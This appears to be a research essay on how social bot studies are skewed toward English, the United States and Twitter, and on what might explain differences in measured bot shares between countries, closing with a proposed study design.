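Nobody appears to have published a count of political bot studies by the country whose politics they cover. The closest substitute is a review by Ng and colleagues of 51 papers that introduced bot detectors. In 43 of them, the training posts were mainly in English. Five others used Italian, German, Portuguese or Chinese data, sometimes alongside English, and three aimed to cover several languages or all of them. The reviewers count 48 papers that used data from X, though their list includes four about Facebook, Instagram or the Chinese network Renren. The only elections on the list are American.

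Ng and colleagues started from one well-known 2016 article, *The Rise of Social Bots*, and followed citations until they kept finding the same papers. This method would tend to miss a detector described in a Brazilian or Japanese journal that none of those papers cited, so the true imbalance is probably a little smaller than the one they found.

The country a study covers is a separate matter from the language of the detector's training data. *Social Bots*, a handbook chapter by Botometer's developers, identifies elections as the most popular topic in bot research and cites ten studies of elections and referendums. Seven concern the United States or Britain, and the others concern France, Germany and Catalonia. The ten are illustrations rather than a representative sample, but none concerns Asia, Africa or Latin America. *An Analysis of Socialbots Activity and Influence in Modern Japanese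 Social Media* cites an earlier team's observation that researchers had rarely studied bots in political events outside Western countries.

Researchers have counted studies of online activism more carefully. In *Where is the Global South?*, Özkula and Reilly (2024) examined 315 journal articles from 2011 to 2018 and recorded the location of each case, the authors' affiliations and the platforms studied. Most cases came from richer countries, above all the United States. In an earlier conference version, Özkula and Reilly (2022) explain that the size of the gap is hard to state because many articles follow a hashtag such as #BlackLivesMatter. Its users live in many countries, so the researchers could not assign those articles to one place.

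The parallel with bot research is imperfect because Özkula and Reilly left out articles in languages other than English and articles about parties, governments and election campaigns, which are the main subjects of political bot research. But two neighbouring fields show a similar pattern. *From tweets to power* (2025), a review of 52 influential articles on political communication on Twitter, found that American and European scholarship dominated. *Research Trends in Social Media's Role in Political Campaigns* found that the United States, Britain and India accounted for 59% of publications in its field. India's place in the top three suggests that researchers' use of English matters as well as their country's wealth.

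### Where the labelled accounts come from

Labelling accounts is slow and expensive, so people who build new detectors tend to reuse the same few labelled collections. Many of these come from Indiana University, whose volunteers labelled accounts with English-language profiles, or from a group of Italian computer scientists. As a result, Italian is better represented than Spanish, Arabic or Hindi, which have far more speakers.

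Figures from Ng and colleagues seem at first to contradict this. They took nine collections from Indiana's public repository and counted a user as writing mainly in English if X had marked at least 80% of their posts as English. On average, only about 40% of users met this condition.

| Labelled collection | Users counted as writing mainly in English |
|---|---|
| Accounts that reposted Italian tweets | 9.5% |
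| Accounts that posted about company shares | 41.0% |
| Accounts from complaints by Botometer users | 47.5% |
| Accounts hand-labelled at Indiana | 50.4% |
| Accounts from the 2018 American midterm elections | 56.8% |

The last two rows suggest that the rule misclassifies many English speakers. It is hard to believe that 43% of the accounts in a collection about American elections, or half of the accounts with English-language profiles, post mainly in other languages. Posts that consist only of a link, a name or a few emojis may not count as English, and a modest number of these would put a user below 80%. The collections are probably much more English than the 40% average suggests.

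Reuse of the standard datasets also explains why researchers outside the United States often add to the imbalance. Two of the seven people who built BotPercent work at Xi'an Jiaotong University in China, where the government blocks X. They still trained and tested their system on the standard datasets, partly because a new detector has to beat older ones on the same accounts before other researchers take it seriously. A team that labelled 5,000 Vietnamese accounts instead would have no earlier results to compare with.

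### Software that works best in English

Researchers with data in several languages often lack the programs to analyse them. *Anticipated versus Actual Effects of Platform Design Change* (2022), a study of how Twitter's longer character limit changed people's posts, covers grammar and meaning only in English tweets. The researchers explained that no tools could annotate all the languages in their study consistently.

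Fröhling and colleagues had the same problem in their study of bot accusations in nine languages. Their program for rating how abusive posts were did not cover Arabic, German, Japanese or Korean, so they translated those posts into English first. Translation can lose insults, irony and slang, which are very important when studying political abuse. BotPercent relies on an English sentiment list and on language models trained almost entirely on English.

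This obstacle has become smaller. Fröhling and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, to label random samples of 3,200 posts per language, and current models handle far more languages well. Researchers still need people who can check the results. The team paid speakers of each language to label 200 posts, with three people judging each one, which many university departments could afford.

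### The 2016 election, American money and where researchers work

Bot research grew quickly after Donald Trump won the 2016 American presidential election. Zhao describes this increase in *Who is Spreading Misinformation* but traces the subject back to the 2010 American midterm elections. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*, a survey by the Italian computer scientist Stefano Cresci, begins with the morning after Trump's victory. By 2020, researchers were publishing more than 200 works a year on social bots, according to *Social Bots*.

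The 2016 election probably made bots a more attractive subject, but Botometer also became freely available at about the same time, and Twitter's data were still free. A graduate student in 2018 could score thousands of accounts without writing a detector, so the field might have grown considerably even if Trump had lost.

The US government has funded some of this work. Ng and colleagues thank the US Navy's research office and the US Army, along with the Knight Foundation, an American charity. Their Navy grant is named "Bothunter", like the detector that another team at the same university used on elections in Indonesia, the Philippines, Taiwan and Singapore. Tan and colleagues list as funders DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence services. Before 2016, DARPA ran a bot-detection contest about a 2015 influence campaign, and four of Botometer's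 developers co-wrote the published account.

These funding acknowledgements are weak evidence that sponsors chose the countries. IARPA's grant to Tan and colleagues came from a programme on identifying who wrote a text, not one on elections. Tan and colleagues also criticise existing work for focusing on American politics, and they are among the few who have compared countries. Defence money may have had more influence on which foreign languages researchers studied. A military sponsor has more reason to care about Chinese, Russian and Arabic, the languages that Ng and Carley chose for Multilingual BotBuster, than about Portuguese or Swahili.

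Researchers also tend to study the politics they know. *Social Bots* had seven authors, six of whom worked at American universities and one in Istanbul. Someone who grew up with American elections can choose sensible hashtags and recognise a parody account without help, but would need to hire people who know Thai politics to study it.

Some ambitious studies have looked beyond the United States and English. SecurityWeek reported that a University of Oxford team analysed tens of millions of posts on seven platforms between 2015 and 2017 in nine countries: Brazil, Canada, China, Germany, Poland, Russia, Taiwan, Ukraine and the United States.

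### Twitter was the platform researchers could reach

Orabi, Mouheb and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Bots in Social Media*, reviewed work on bot detection from 2010 to 2019 and found that most of it dealt only with Twitter. Research on activism also favours Twitter. Özkula, Reilly and Hayes (2022), in *Easy Data, Usual Suspects, Same Old Places?*, used the same 315 articles to test a claim that researchers favour "easy data", meaning data they can download cheaply and in bulk. Of the 198 articles that used digital data, 120 (61%) used Twitter, and 83 of those 120 used hashtags to collect at least some of their material.

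Researchers focused on the United States and English mainly for convenience. Facebook was unwilling to share data on individual accounts. After the March 2018 revelation that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook users' data, other platforms restricted outside access further. This left Twitter as the easiest large platform to study. In January 2021 it opened more of its data to academics, and Fröhling and colleagues used this access to search twelve years of posts.

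Twitter may also have had more bots than its rivals. The Oxford team considered it more vulnerable because users could open anonymous accounts and outside programmers could easily connect their software to it. That open connection helped both bot operators and researchers, so some of the attention to Twitter was justified. Nobody has measured the other platforms well enough to tell how much of the attention came from Twitter having more bots and how much from its being easier to study.

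In many countries, studying Twitter (now X) misses most of the political discussion. China blocks the platform, and its citizens argue on Weibo and WeChat. Russia blocked it in March 2022, after invading Ukraine, and much of the political discussion there moved to Telegram. Indian party organisers planned their Twitter campaigns in WhatsApp groups. Sri Lankans used Facebook pages and groups to share grievances and keep up morale during the 2022 protests, according to research described in the *Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) of Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media.

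Even in countries where people use Twitter, its users are often not typical citizens. Özkula and colleagues cite earlier work describing them as richer, better educated and more concentrated in Western countries than the general public. In a country where mainly journalists and students use the platform, even an accurate estimate of the share of bots applies only to a small group.

Giving researchers access to the other platforms would not alone produce comparable figures. A WhatsApp group has no public follower count or trending list, so a campaign there may rely on the same people forwarding messages to hundreds of groups. People can buy subscribers for a Telegram channel or views on TikTok, but views usually come without a visible list of viewers. A researcher who sees only the total number of views cannot calculate what share came from bots.

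Some of the best data have come from companies that cooperated with researchers. Ng and colleagues list a detector for Renren that analysed the order of users' clicks. Outsiders cannot see clicks, but they are difficult for a simple program to fake, and analysing them requires no knowledge of the user's language.

### What researchers lost in 2023

Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company. Many projects stopped or were suspended, including studies of bots and spam, according to *Social Bots*. A new $5,000-a-month plan let customers download a million posts a month. At that rate, the 437 million posts in Pacheco's Brazilian collection would have cost about $2.2 million and taken 36 years to download. Larger contracts were available, but few universities could afford them.

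The change directly affected bot detectors because they need fresh data on each account. When someone entered a username, Botometer requested the account's profile and posts from Twitter and calculated a score from them, as *Computational Propaganda Theory and Bot Detection System* (2024) explains. Without that access, Botometer could offer only scores based on data from before the change. A researcher studying a 2026 election in Colombia cannot simply run it on the accounts taking part.

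In 2019, Twitter stopped revealing whether a user had switched on location sharing, which had been an important clue for bot detectors. Researchers also had to adapt their programs when the company moved to a new version of its data service.

The closure has also confined researchers to older training datasets, according to *Social Media Bot Detection Research*. These datasets contain few accounts run by modern language models, and nobody can cheaply add the languages that were missing in 2022. The closure may therefore have preserved the bias towards English just when better multilingual software could have reduced it.

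Rich institutions can still buy data or use archives they built earlier, but a university in Dhaka or La Paz can usually do neither. Even the Indiana group reports growing barriers to data and a difficult funding environment, and says some researchers have been targeted for their work.

### What European law gives researchers in 2026

The EU's Digital Services Act is the main legal replacement for free access. Its Article 40 covers platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and offers two routes to their data. Under one, researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, can ask a platform directly for data that are already public, such as posts and follower counts. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data.

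The other route covers internal data, which could include the login and device records that platforms use to identify networks of fake accounts. It opened in October 2025, only to researchers affiliated with a research organisation. They apply through a national regulator (for X, the Irish one), which decides whether to send the platform a formal request.

Both routes require research on "systemic risks" in the EU. The Act lists harm to elections and public debate among these risks, so a study of bots in a Polish or Portuguese election could qualify. A study of bots in Brazil, Indonesia or Kenya would be much harder to justify unless it also concerned risks in the EU. The law could therefore improve the evidence on bots in languages such as Polish or Greek while doing little for most of the world.

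Researchers have not always been able to get data they were formally entitled to. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers who wanted public data. Procedures for requesting data were still slow and refusals common in October 2026, according to the CeMAS article on the strikes against Yandex.

### Detectors that do not need to know the language

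Some bot detectors don't use the text of posts. One method, published in 2016, compares when accounts post. Two people may happen to post at the same second once, but they are very unlikely to do so dozens of times, so the program looks for accounts with nearly the same pattern of activity, allowing for short delays. Checking every pair among a million accounts would take about 500 billion comparisons, so the program first groups accounts with similar patterns and compares only those within a group.

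Other detectors use only profile data. One in the review by Ng and colleagues uses just five counts: posts written, followers, accounts followed, posts liked and lists that include the account. Another looks for handles of 15 random characters, which some people create in bulk by accepting the names the software suggests. This check works the same way for Thai and American accounts because handles never contain Thai letters.

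These methods do not need to process Thai or Arabic, but they still rely on assumptions about how people behave. Ng and colleagues point out that posting frequency, device sharing and self-presentation differ between regions, and that social media use in parts of Africa and Southeast Asia is often collective. An account shared by several relatives could post at all hours, which a program might count as a sign of automation. Language cannot fully explain Botometer's errors, since its language-independent score was much less accurate for German politicians than for American ones.

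Timing methods also miss bots that post on their own schedules, and they flag volunteers who post a prepared slogan at the same time. *Social Bots* recommends looking for coordinated groups partly because labelled accounts are scarce, but also notes that not all coordinated accounts are automated. Counting coordinated accounts is therefore slightly different from counting bots.

The alternative is a detector that can process many languages, such as Multilingual BotBuster. Ng and colleagues tested it on the nine labelled collections and found an average accuracy of 98.7% for users who wrote mainly in English and about 97% for the others. These averages may understate the difference, because the second group probably includes many English speakers. In the collection about company shares, the detector misclassified 1.2% of the English group and 7.1% of the other group.

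A detector can also have high overall accuracy but miss many bots when most accounts belong to people. Ng and colleagues recommend comparing how often a detector catches bots and how often it wrongly flags people in each group of users, but they report only accuracy for their test.

Fröhling and colleagues give clearer evidence that a multilingual model can fail in some languages. They trained a version of multilingual BERT, the model behind Multilingual BotBuster, on English examples only to recognise bot accusations. It then found about 48% of the accusations in German and French, 5% in Japanese and 1% in Arabic. Finding accusations is a different task from finding bots, but both depend on applying what a model learned from English to other languages.

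The same team got much better results by combining two classifiers for each language. One classified the original posts and was trained on examples labelled by GPT-3.5, while the other classified English translations and was trained on the expert-labelled English examples. Together they found 62% of the Japanese accusations and 67% of the Arabic ones. A bot detector could work in a similar way, but its makers would still need local people to label accounts from each country, if only to check how often it was wrong.

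### Regions with almost no measurements

Published bot shares are scarce for most of Africa outside Nigeria, especially the continent's French- and Portuguese-speaking countries. They are also scarce for Central Asia, the Caucasus, Central America, and mainland Southeast Asia, including Vietnam, Cambodia and Myanmar. In South Asia, most research covers India, and there is little on Pakistan, Bangladesh, Nepal and Sri Lanka.

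Some of these countries appear in the worldwide inventory of vaccine debates or on BotPercent's map, but nobody has checked the detectors behind those figures against local accounts. For the Arab countries, there is more evidence of individual operations, such as the networks linked to Saudi Arabia and Egypt that Twitter removed, than of the share of bots in ordinary political debate.

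## What could explain differences in bot share between countries

Detectors that handle some languages worse than others could account for many of the gaps in measured bot share between countries. Some gaps may still be real, since two leaders may have different kinds of followers, X may matter more in one country than in the other, or one country may have been about to vote. Each explanation would leave a different pattern in the figures, so researchers can test it, at least roughly, against existing results.

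### Followers who live abroad

A leader's followers live in many countries, so a bot share among them is not a measure of one country's public. In an invented example, 6% of two leaders' domestic followers are bots, and so are 12% of their foreign followers. Foreigners make up 40% of the first leader's audience and 5% of the second's. The two bot shares are

0.60 × 6% + 0.40 × 12% = 8.4%

0.95 × 6% + 0.05 × 12% = 6.3%.

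Suppose the share of foreign followers is 35 points higher for one country's leader than for another's, and the bot rate is 6 points higher among foreign followers than domestic ones. The first leader's bot share is then 2.1 points higher (0.35 × 6). In this example, a newspaper would report that the first country has a third more bots than the second, although the two publics are alike. Audience make-up can therefore explain a ranking only if leaders differ a lot in their share of foreign followers and foreign followers are more often bots.

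Leaders probably differ a lot in their share of foreign followers. Gonzalez, Cuevas and colleagues (2011), in *Where are my followers?*, used the places people gave on their profiles to locate about a million Twitter users and 16.5 million of their followers. The table shows how often a user's followers lived in the same country as the user, and what the bot share would be at the rates in the example.

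| Country | Followers in the same country, 2011 | Bot share at the example's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Almost 80% | 7.2% |
| United States | More than 70% | Under 7.8% |
| Spain | 41% | 9.5% |
| United Kingdom | 34% | 10.0% |
| Canada | 31% | 10.1% |
| Australia | About 25% | 10.5% |

Nearly half of the followers of Australian and Canadian users lived in the United States. The differences between countries were larger among popular users. Well-known British users had most of their followers in the United States, while Brazilian users had 80% to 90% of theirs in Brazil, however popular they were. A British prime minister may therefore have a much larger share of foreign followers than a Brazilian president.

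This fits Tan and colleagues' finding in BotPercent that English-speaking countries were generally above average. It fits less well with the United States ranking first, since Americans had mostly American followers. But more popular American users had followers who lived farther away, and the president is among the most followed people in the world.

France was among the lowest in BotPercent's ranking, which seems to be a counterexample, but the French audience had probably become more domestic since 2011. In that year, French users' followers were split about evenly between France, the United States and everywhere else, which would give a bot share of about 10% at the example's rates. For *Who are Political Retweeters?*, Gurchani (2020) collected the 10,000 accounts that most often reposted each of five candidates in the 2017 presidential election. About 60% of these accounts gave a location,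 and 77% of those were in France.

The share of reposters in France also varied by candidate. Among accounts that could be located, it was 82% for the conservative François Fillon, 77% for Emmanuel Macron and 69% for Marine Le Pen of the far right, who had more American and Italian reposters than the others. At the example's rates, Fillon's bot share would be 7.1% and Le Pen's 7.8%, so a 13-point difference in foreign support changes the result by less than one point. These figures cover only accounts that reposted the candidates, but Gurchani found a similar mix of languages among 50,000 randomly chosen followers of the same politicians.

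### What X's country labels can add

It is harder to establish whether foreign followers are more often bots, because accounts can lie about where they are. In November 2025, X began to show on each profile its estimate of the account's country or region, based on internet addresses. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, used these labels to study 8,200 accounts that said they were in the United States and mentioned American politics in their profiles. The researchers chose the accounts so that X's label agreed with the claim for half of them and contradicted it for the other half, so the split does not show how common false locations are.

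The accounts with contradictory labels posted more about cryptocurrency and more material that looked like scams than the others, but they did not lean further left or right. When the researchers later checked, X had suspended 125 of the 4,100 accounts with contradictory labels (3.0%) and 14 of the 4,100 others (0.3%). This somewhat supports a higher bot rate among foreign followers, but a suspended account is not necessarily a bot. The comparison also leaves out foreigners who are open about where they live, such as a Mexican student in Texas who follows Mexico's president, and there is no obvious reason to think such accounts are bots.

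The labels seem to have exposed deception in many cases. After X introduced them, accounts labelled as African posted 29.2% less than they would have on the trend of accounts with matching locations, and those labelled as Asian posted 24.4% less. Accounts labelled as European hardly changed. Chuai and colleagues suggest that a European label more often belongs to someone who has simply moved. If many accounts do misstate their location, a study that sorts followers by profile location, as most have, will count some foreign accounts as domestic.

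Sorting by X's labels has other problems. Users may display a region instead of a country, and "Africa" was one of the five most common labels among the contradictory accounts. A VPN routes users' traffic through another place, so it can make them appear to be abroad. That matters most where governments block X, because a Russian who needs a VPN to read it would look like a foreign follower of a Russian politician. Michigan Public (2025) reported that researchers who study covert accounts value the labels but do not consider them reliable enough to use alone. Nobody appears to have published the labels of any leader's followers, so the example's rates of 6% and 12% remain assumptions.

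### How many people use X

Countries also differ in how widely X is used. In the parts of the world where Ng and Carley found very few bots, X has an average of 0.6 million users. They reason that bot operators have little to gain from such a small audience. In Myanmar, the military government also blocked the platform for a time after the 2021 coup.

That reasoning is about the number of bots, and a country with more bots does not necessarily have a higher share of them. If operators send bots in proportion to the audience, a small country will have fewer bots than a large one but the same share. Ng and Carley believe they found this pattern, because neither a country's wealth nor its population predicted its bot share. If similar numbers of bots instead join every debate, their share will be highest in the smallest debates.

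Uyheng and Carley favour something like the second account for their four Asian elections, and their figures allow a simple test. The table uses their estimate of the number of people in each debate and adds 22,000 bots to each.

| Election | People in the debate | Share with 22,000 bots | Share they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia 2019 | 182,000 | 11% | 11% |
| Philippines 2019 | 202,000 | 10% | 11% |
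| Taiwan 2020 | 65,000 | 25% | 25% |
| Singapore 2020 | 31,000 | 42% | 27% |

Assuming the same number of bots in every country gives almost exactly the measured bot share for three countries but is far off for Singapore, which had only about 11,000 bots. Four countries are too few to settle whether this explains the differences, and the detector's mistakes affect every number in the table. Still, the pattern is a good reason to compare bot shares only between debates of similar size.

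It also matters who uses X and for what. By May 2018 the leaders or foreign ministers of 187 of the 193 UN members were on Twitter, according to the public relations agency BCW. But Twiplomacy found that in 2016 the median government leader's Twitter account had 14,000 followers, while the median Facebook page had 31,000 likes. A politician with a limited budget for fake popularity would often have done better to spend it on Facebook.

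Many politicians also use X without arguing on it. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) tests the political leanings of language models. The researchers collected 108,125 posts that 216 politicians in 27 countries had published since January 2023, and kept only original posts about disputed matters, without links or mentions of other accounts. Ethiopia, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Tunisia had too few of these to stay in the study. The researchers had left out South Korea earlier, partly because its politicians use X less for political messages.

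Nigeria was also among the countries with the lowest bot shares in BotPercent's ranking. Its leaders may have attracted few bots because little of the political contest took place on their accounts. But the posts are more recent than the ranking, and Nigerian politics on X involves many people besides the few politicians in the collection. Saudi Arabia is evidence that the connection is weak, because Twitter repeatedly removed networks linked to that country.

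### Spam accounts and famous people

Spam accounts may follow famous people to look like ordinary users. If this were the main cause of the differences between countries, bot share would rise with the size of a leader's audience, which varies widely. In 2018 Narendra Modi's personal account had 42 million followers, 3,000 times as many as the median leader had in 2016, and BCW ranked only Donald Trump and the Pope above him.

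The United States tops BotPercent's ranking, which fits this explanation, but other evidence does not. When Twitter removed suspicious accounts in July 2018, Barack Obama lost a smaller percentage of his followers than the average account studied. Among European politicians, popular members of the radical right lost a larger share of their followers than equally popular members of other parties.

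Tan and colleagues' figures for celebrities suggest that subject matter matters too. They ran BotPercent on everyone who commented on the posts of 28 celebrities in the last nine days of 2022. The share of bots was much higher for celebrities known for cryptocurrency than for any other group, and it was above average for those known for technology. Sports stars and entertainers are also famous, but they offer bots fewer chances to promote dubious investments. Commenters are a different group from followers, so the result does not rule out an effect of fame on follower counts.

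### The market for followers

Buying followers would produce almost the opposite pattern from spam bots that follow famous accounts. Suppose 5% of a leader's followers are bots and someone buys the leader another 10,000. For a leader with 14,000 followers, the bot share would jump from 5% to 45%. For one with 42 million, it would rise by about two hundredths of a percentage point. If purchases were the main cause of the differences between countries, bot shares would vary widely among small accounts and little among large ones. A chart of bot share against number of followers would show whether they do, but Tan and colleagues published neither figure for any country.

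The price of verifying a fake account gives some idea of how easily a buyer can fake popularity. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks what it costs to pass the text-message check that most platforms require for a new account. Min (2025) reported for Euronews that the index covers more than 500 platforms and that some checks cost as little as 8 cents. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, analyses the index's prices. Over the year to July 2025, the average price was $4.93 for a Japanese phone number and $3.24 for an Australian one, but $0.26 for an American, $0.10 for a British and $0.08 for a Russian one.

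Dek explains the gap mainly by the price of SIM cards. The best verifications need a physical card, and sellers keep large banks of phones for the purpose. In the University of Cambridge's announcement, Dek adds that expensive SIM cards probably hold down malicious activity. Yet studies of Japanese debates have found some of the highest bot shares outside Russia, even though SIM cards are expensive in Japan. Detector errors may explain part of this. The local price also may not matter, because someone who wants to influence Japanese users can register accounts with cheap numbers from another country, and X does not show other users the number behind an account.

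The index offers some evidence for this. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, fake accounts became more expensive on Telegram and WhatsApp, two of the eight platforms examined, but there was no similar rise on Facebook or Instagram. A WhatsApp message from a stranger shows the country code of the sender's number, so a campaign needs local numbers to look local. X is more like Facebook in this respect, but its new country labels may make it riskier to use accounts run from abroad.

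Sellers and spammers also choose their targets for profit rather than politics. Chuai and colleagues conclude that many accounts with false locations look at least as much like cross-border fraud as like foreign propaganda. X adds another financial incentive by paying popular accounts a share of its revenue. *X's new location feature exposes political accounts based outside the U.S* (Axios, 2025) mentions this as a possible motive for foreigners who pose as supporters of Donald Trump. The payments began in 2023, probably too late to affect BotPercent's ranking, but they could attract more fake accounts to American politics and so affect any newer ranking.

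### Polarisation and the parties in power

Bots may also be more common where politics is more divided. Tan and colleagues found signs of this within the United States. Among accounts that commented on American news organisations' posts, bots were least common at centrist outlets and more common the further an outlet leaned left or right. The share was slightly higher on the right than on the left. But partisan outlets also attract people who comment many times a day, and a detector may mistake some of them for bots.

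Findings about American news outlets are weak evidence about differences between countries. In the Asian elections, Singapore had the highest share of bots, although the same party has governed it since 1959 and its elections are rarely close. Taiwan's presidential contest was far more competitive, but its bot share was nearly the same as Singapore's. Arguing over how divided each country was would not help much, because the size of the debate already fits most of the results.

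The evidence for differences between parties is stronger. Sweden's defence research agency analysed almost 600,000 tweets from more than 45,000 accounts before the 2018 election. It found that support for the anti-immigration Sweden Democrats was 40% more common among bots than among genuine accounts, as quoted in Fox 5 NY's *Study notes surge in automated Twitter accounts*. The Independent's report is inconsistent on this point, and the quotation confirms the version in its subheading. The agency did not say who ran the bots.

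A small party's devoted supporters can produce online activity that looks very much like the work of bots. DFRLab's *#ElectionWatch*, an investigation by a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, examined Alternative for Sweden, a far-right party with no seats in parliament. The party had almost twice as many Facebook followers as the smallest party with seats. DFRLab judged the activity around its posts to be highly coordinated but possibly genuine.

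These party differences could make a country's rank depend on who holds office. If radical-right politicians have more bots among their followers in every country, a country would rise in a ranking based on leaders' followers when such a party won an election and fall when it lost, even if the rest of its public did not change. Measuring bot share among the followers of both the head of government and the opposition leader would show whether this happens.

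### Governments that pay people instead

A government could also pay people to comment instead of using bots, in which case bot shares would be low in some countries where manipulation is common. The Philippines seems to fit this explanation. Interview research there has described advertising and public relations professionals who hire influencers and pay people to run fake accounts by hand, and Uyheng and Carley found one of the two lowest bot shares in their comparison there. The other was in Indonesia, where paid political commentators are familiar enough to have their own name, "buzzers".

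However, the two largest debates would be expected to have the same low bot shares whatever the governments did. Paid commentators and bots can also coexist, as in Russia, where the government's change of tactics after the protests of 2011 and 2012 created a market for both.

No published figure allows a proper comparison of human effort between countries. University of Oxford researchers have compiled inventories of the countries where governments or parties organise manipulation on social media. The inventories rely heavily on press reports, so a country with a free press and curious journalists is more likely to appear. They can show that a government pays commentators, but seldom how many there are or how much they post. Those numbers usually come from leaked documents or from people who did the work.

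Public reputation is an even poorer guide. Mexicans call accounts that defended President Enrique Peña Nieto "peñabots", and AS/COA, an American organisation that covers Latin America, noted doubts about his follower count in its *Weekly Chart* in 2017. Yet Ng and Carley's inventory, based on posts from 2021, contains hardly any Mexican bots, probably because of the way their program assigned accounts to countries. Mexico also had another president by then. Neither the nickname nor the inventory is strong evidence of the share of bots in Mexican politics.

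Political culture may affect what bots do more clearly than how many there are. In Indonesia, accounts that used more abusive words were more likely to score as bots. In Taiwan they were less likely to, and in Singapore and the Philippines abusive language made no difference. Uyheng and Carley counted abusive words using word lists, which may be more complete for some languages than for others, so people would need to read the posts to check this contrast.

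### Election months and quiet months

Bot activity in a country can change quickly, as it did in Brazil after the 2022 election and in Sweden before the 2018 election. A ranking that uses data from just before a vote in one country and from a quiet summer in another may mainly reflect that difference in timing.

Foreign operations add to this effect because the same network can move from one election to the next. Matryoshka, a Russian operation on X, spreads fake videos with the logos of well-known news organisations. Alliance4Europe's *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X* traces it from Germany's 2025 federal election to German state elections and the Swedish election in 2026, and then to France's 2027 presidential election. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, describes the operation's first known campaign against Sweden, in which one video used the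 German magazine *Der Spiegel*'s branding to accuse companies linked to the Swedish prime minister and the German chancellor of laundering money.

A researcher comparing the three countries in September 2026 could find more bots in Sweden than in France, and the reverse the following spring. Neither result would show a lasting difference between Swedish and French politics. The operation's accounts may be few compared with all the accounts in a debate, so even at its height it could have only a small effect on the bot share.

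Tan and colleagues looked for such changes in American debates. For 11 political subjects, they sampled 1,000 users each quarter from 2012 to 2022. The share of bots discussing immigration rose in spring 2017, after Trump restricted travel from several mainly Muslim countries, and the share discussing abortion rose around the time a draft Supreme Court opinion leaked in 2022. On average, bots made up 6.89% of the accounts discussing immigration and 6.66% of those discussing healthcare.

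Some of these peaks may be due to chance. With 1,000 users and a bot share of 7%, chance often moves the estimate by one and a half points in either direction, and the study contains 484 such estimates. It is also easy to find an event that matches a peak after seeing it. Tan and colleagues connect a rise in bots discussing climate change in summer 2015 with the Paris Agreement, but the Paris conference was not held until that December.

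### A study that could separate the explanations

Timing has the best support among the explanations that concern real bots, because researchers have seen bot shares change within one country while its language and political system stayed the same. The size of the debate has the next best support, though the evidence comes mainly from four elections. Foreign followers probably affect rankings of leaders, but by a few points at most unless foreign accounts are far more likely than domestic ones to be bots. Wealth, population and type of government have little support. Too little is known about purchased followers and paid commentators to judge their importance.

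A better study would take a random sample, on one date, from each leader's whole list of followers instead of the most recent ones. It would also sample followers of the main opposition leader in each country and, in the same week, accounts taking part in a political debate. Researchers could test the effects of fame and scale by recording the size of each audience and each debate.

Next, the researchers would sort the followers by X's country label, with separate groups for accounts that show only a region or that X marks as possibly using a VPN. They could then calculate what each leader's bot share would be if all leaders had the same proportion of foreign followers. In the example at the start of this section, setting that proportion at 20% gives both leaders a bot share of 7.2%, which removes the false difference. *Election Polls on Social Media* (2024), a study of Twitter polls about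 American elections, also treated location and automation separately. It found that foreign accounts were less common around political polls than in random samples, whereas bots were more common.

People who read the local language would have to check a sample of accounts from each country. If a detector's specificity is about 97%, they would need to examine roughly 1,100 real people's accounts to estimate it to within one percentage point. Even then, with a reported bot share of 6.85% and a sensitivity of 80%, the true share would be 3.8% if specificity is 96% and 6.2% if it is 98%. Differences of a point or two between countries would therefore remain uncertain.

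Hand-checking a random sample of 1,200 followers would give an equally precise answer without a detector, if the checkers could recognise the bots. A detector is worthwhile when researchers want to measure many politicians, or the same ones every month. Checking 1,200 accounts in each of ten languages, with three people judging each account, would take 36,000 judgements, or 3,000 hours at five minutes each. That is expensive but within the reach of a well-funded project.

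The checkers should judge separately whether software runs each account and whether the account hides who is behind it. In a country whose government relies on paid commentators, they would then find few bots but many deceptive accounts. They would still miss the most convincing commentators, so researchers would also need interviews and leaked documents.

Researchers could separate the effects of language and politics by choosing countries carefully. They could use the same Spanish-language detector in Spain, Mexico and Argentina, once local readers had checked it in each country. They could also compare language groups under one government, as in Belgium or Switzerland. If French-speaking and Dutch-speaking followers of the same Belgian prime minister had very different bot shares, researchers would first check whether the detector worked equally well in both languages.

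Measuring the same countries repeatedly would do more to explain differences in bot share than adding new countries. With 20 countries, a single explanation would have to account for about a fifth of the variation before researchers could distinguish it from chance, and several explanations would overlap. Monthly measurements over two or three years would let researchers compare each country with itself. When one country votes and its neighbours do not, researchers could use the neighbours to estimate what would have happened without an election. Chuai and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to measure the effect of X's country labels.
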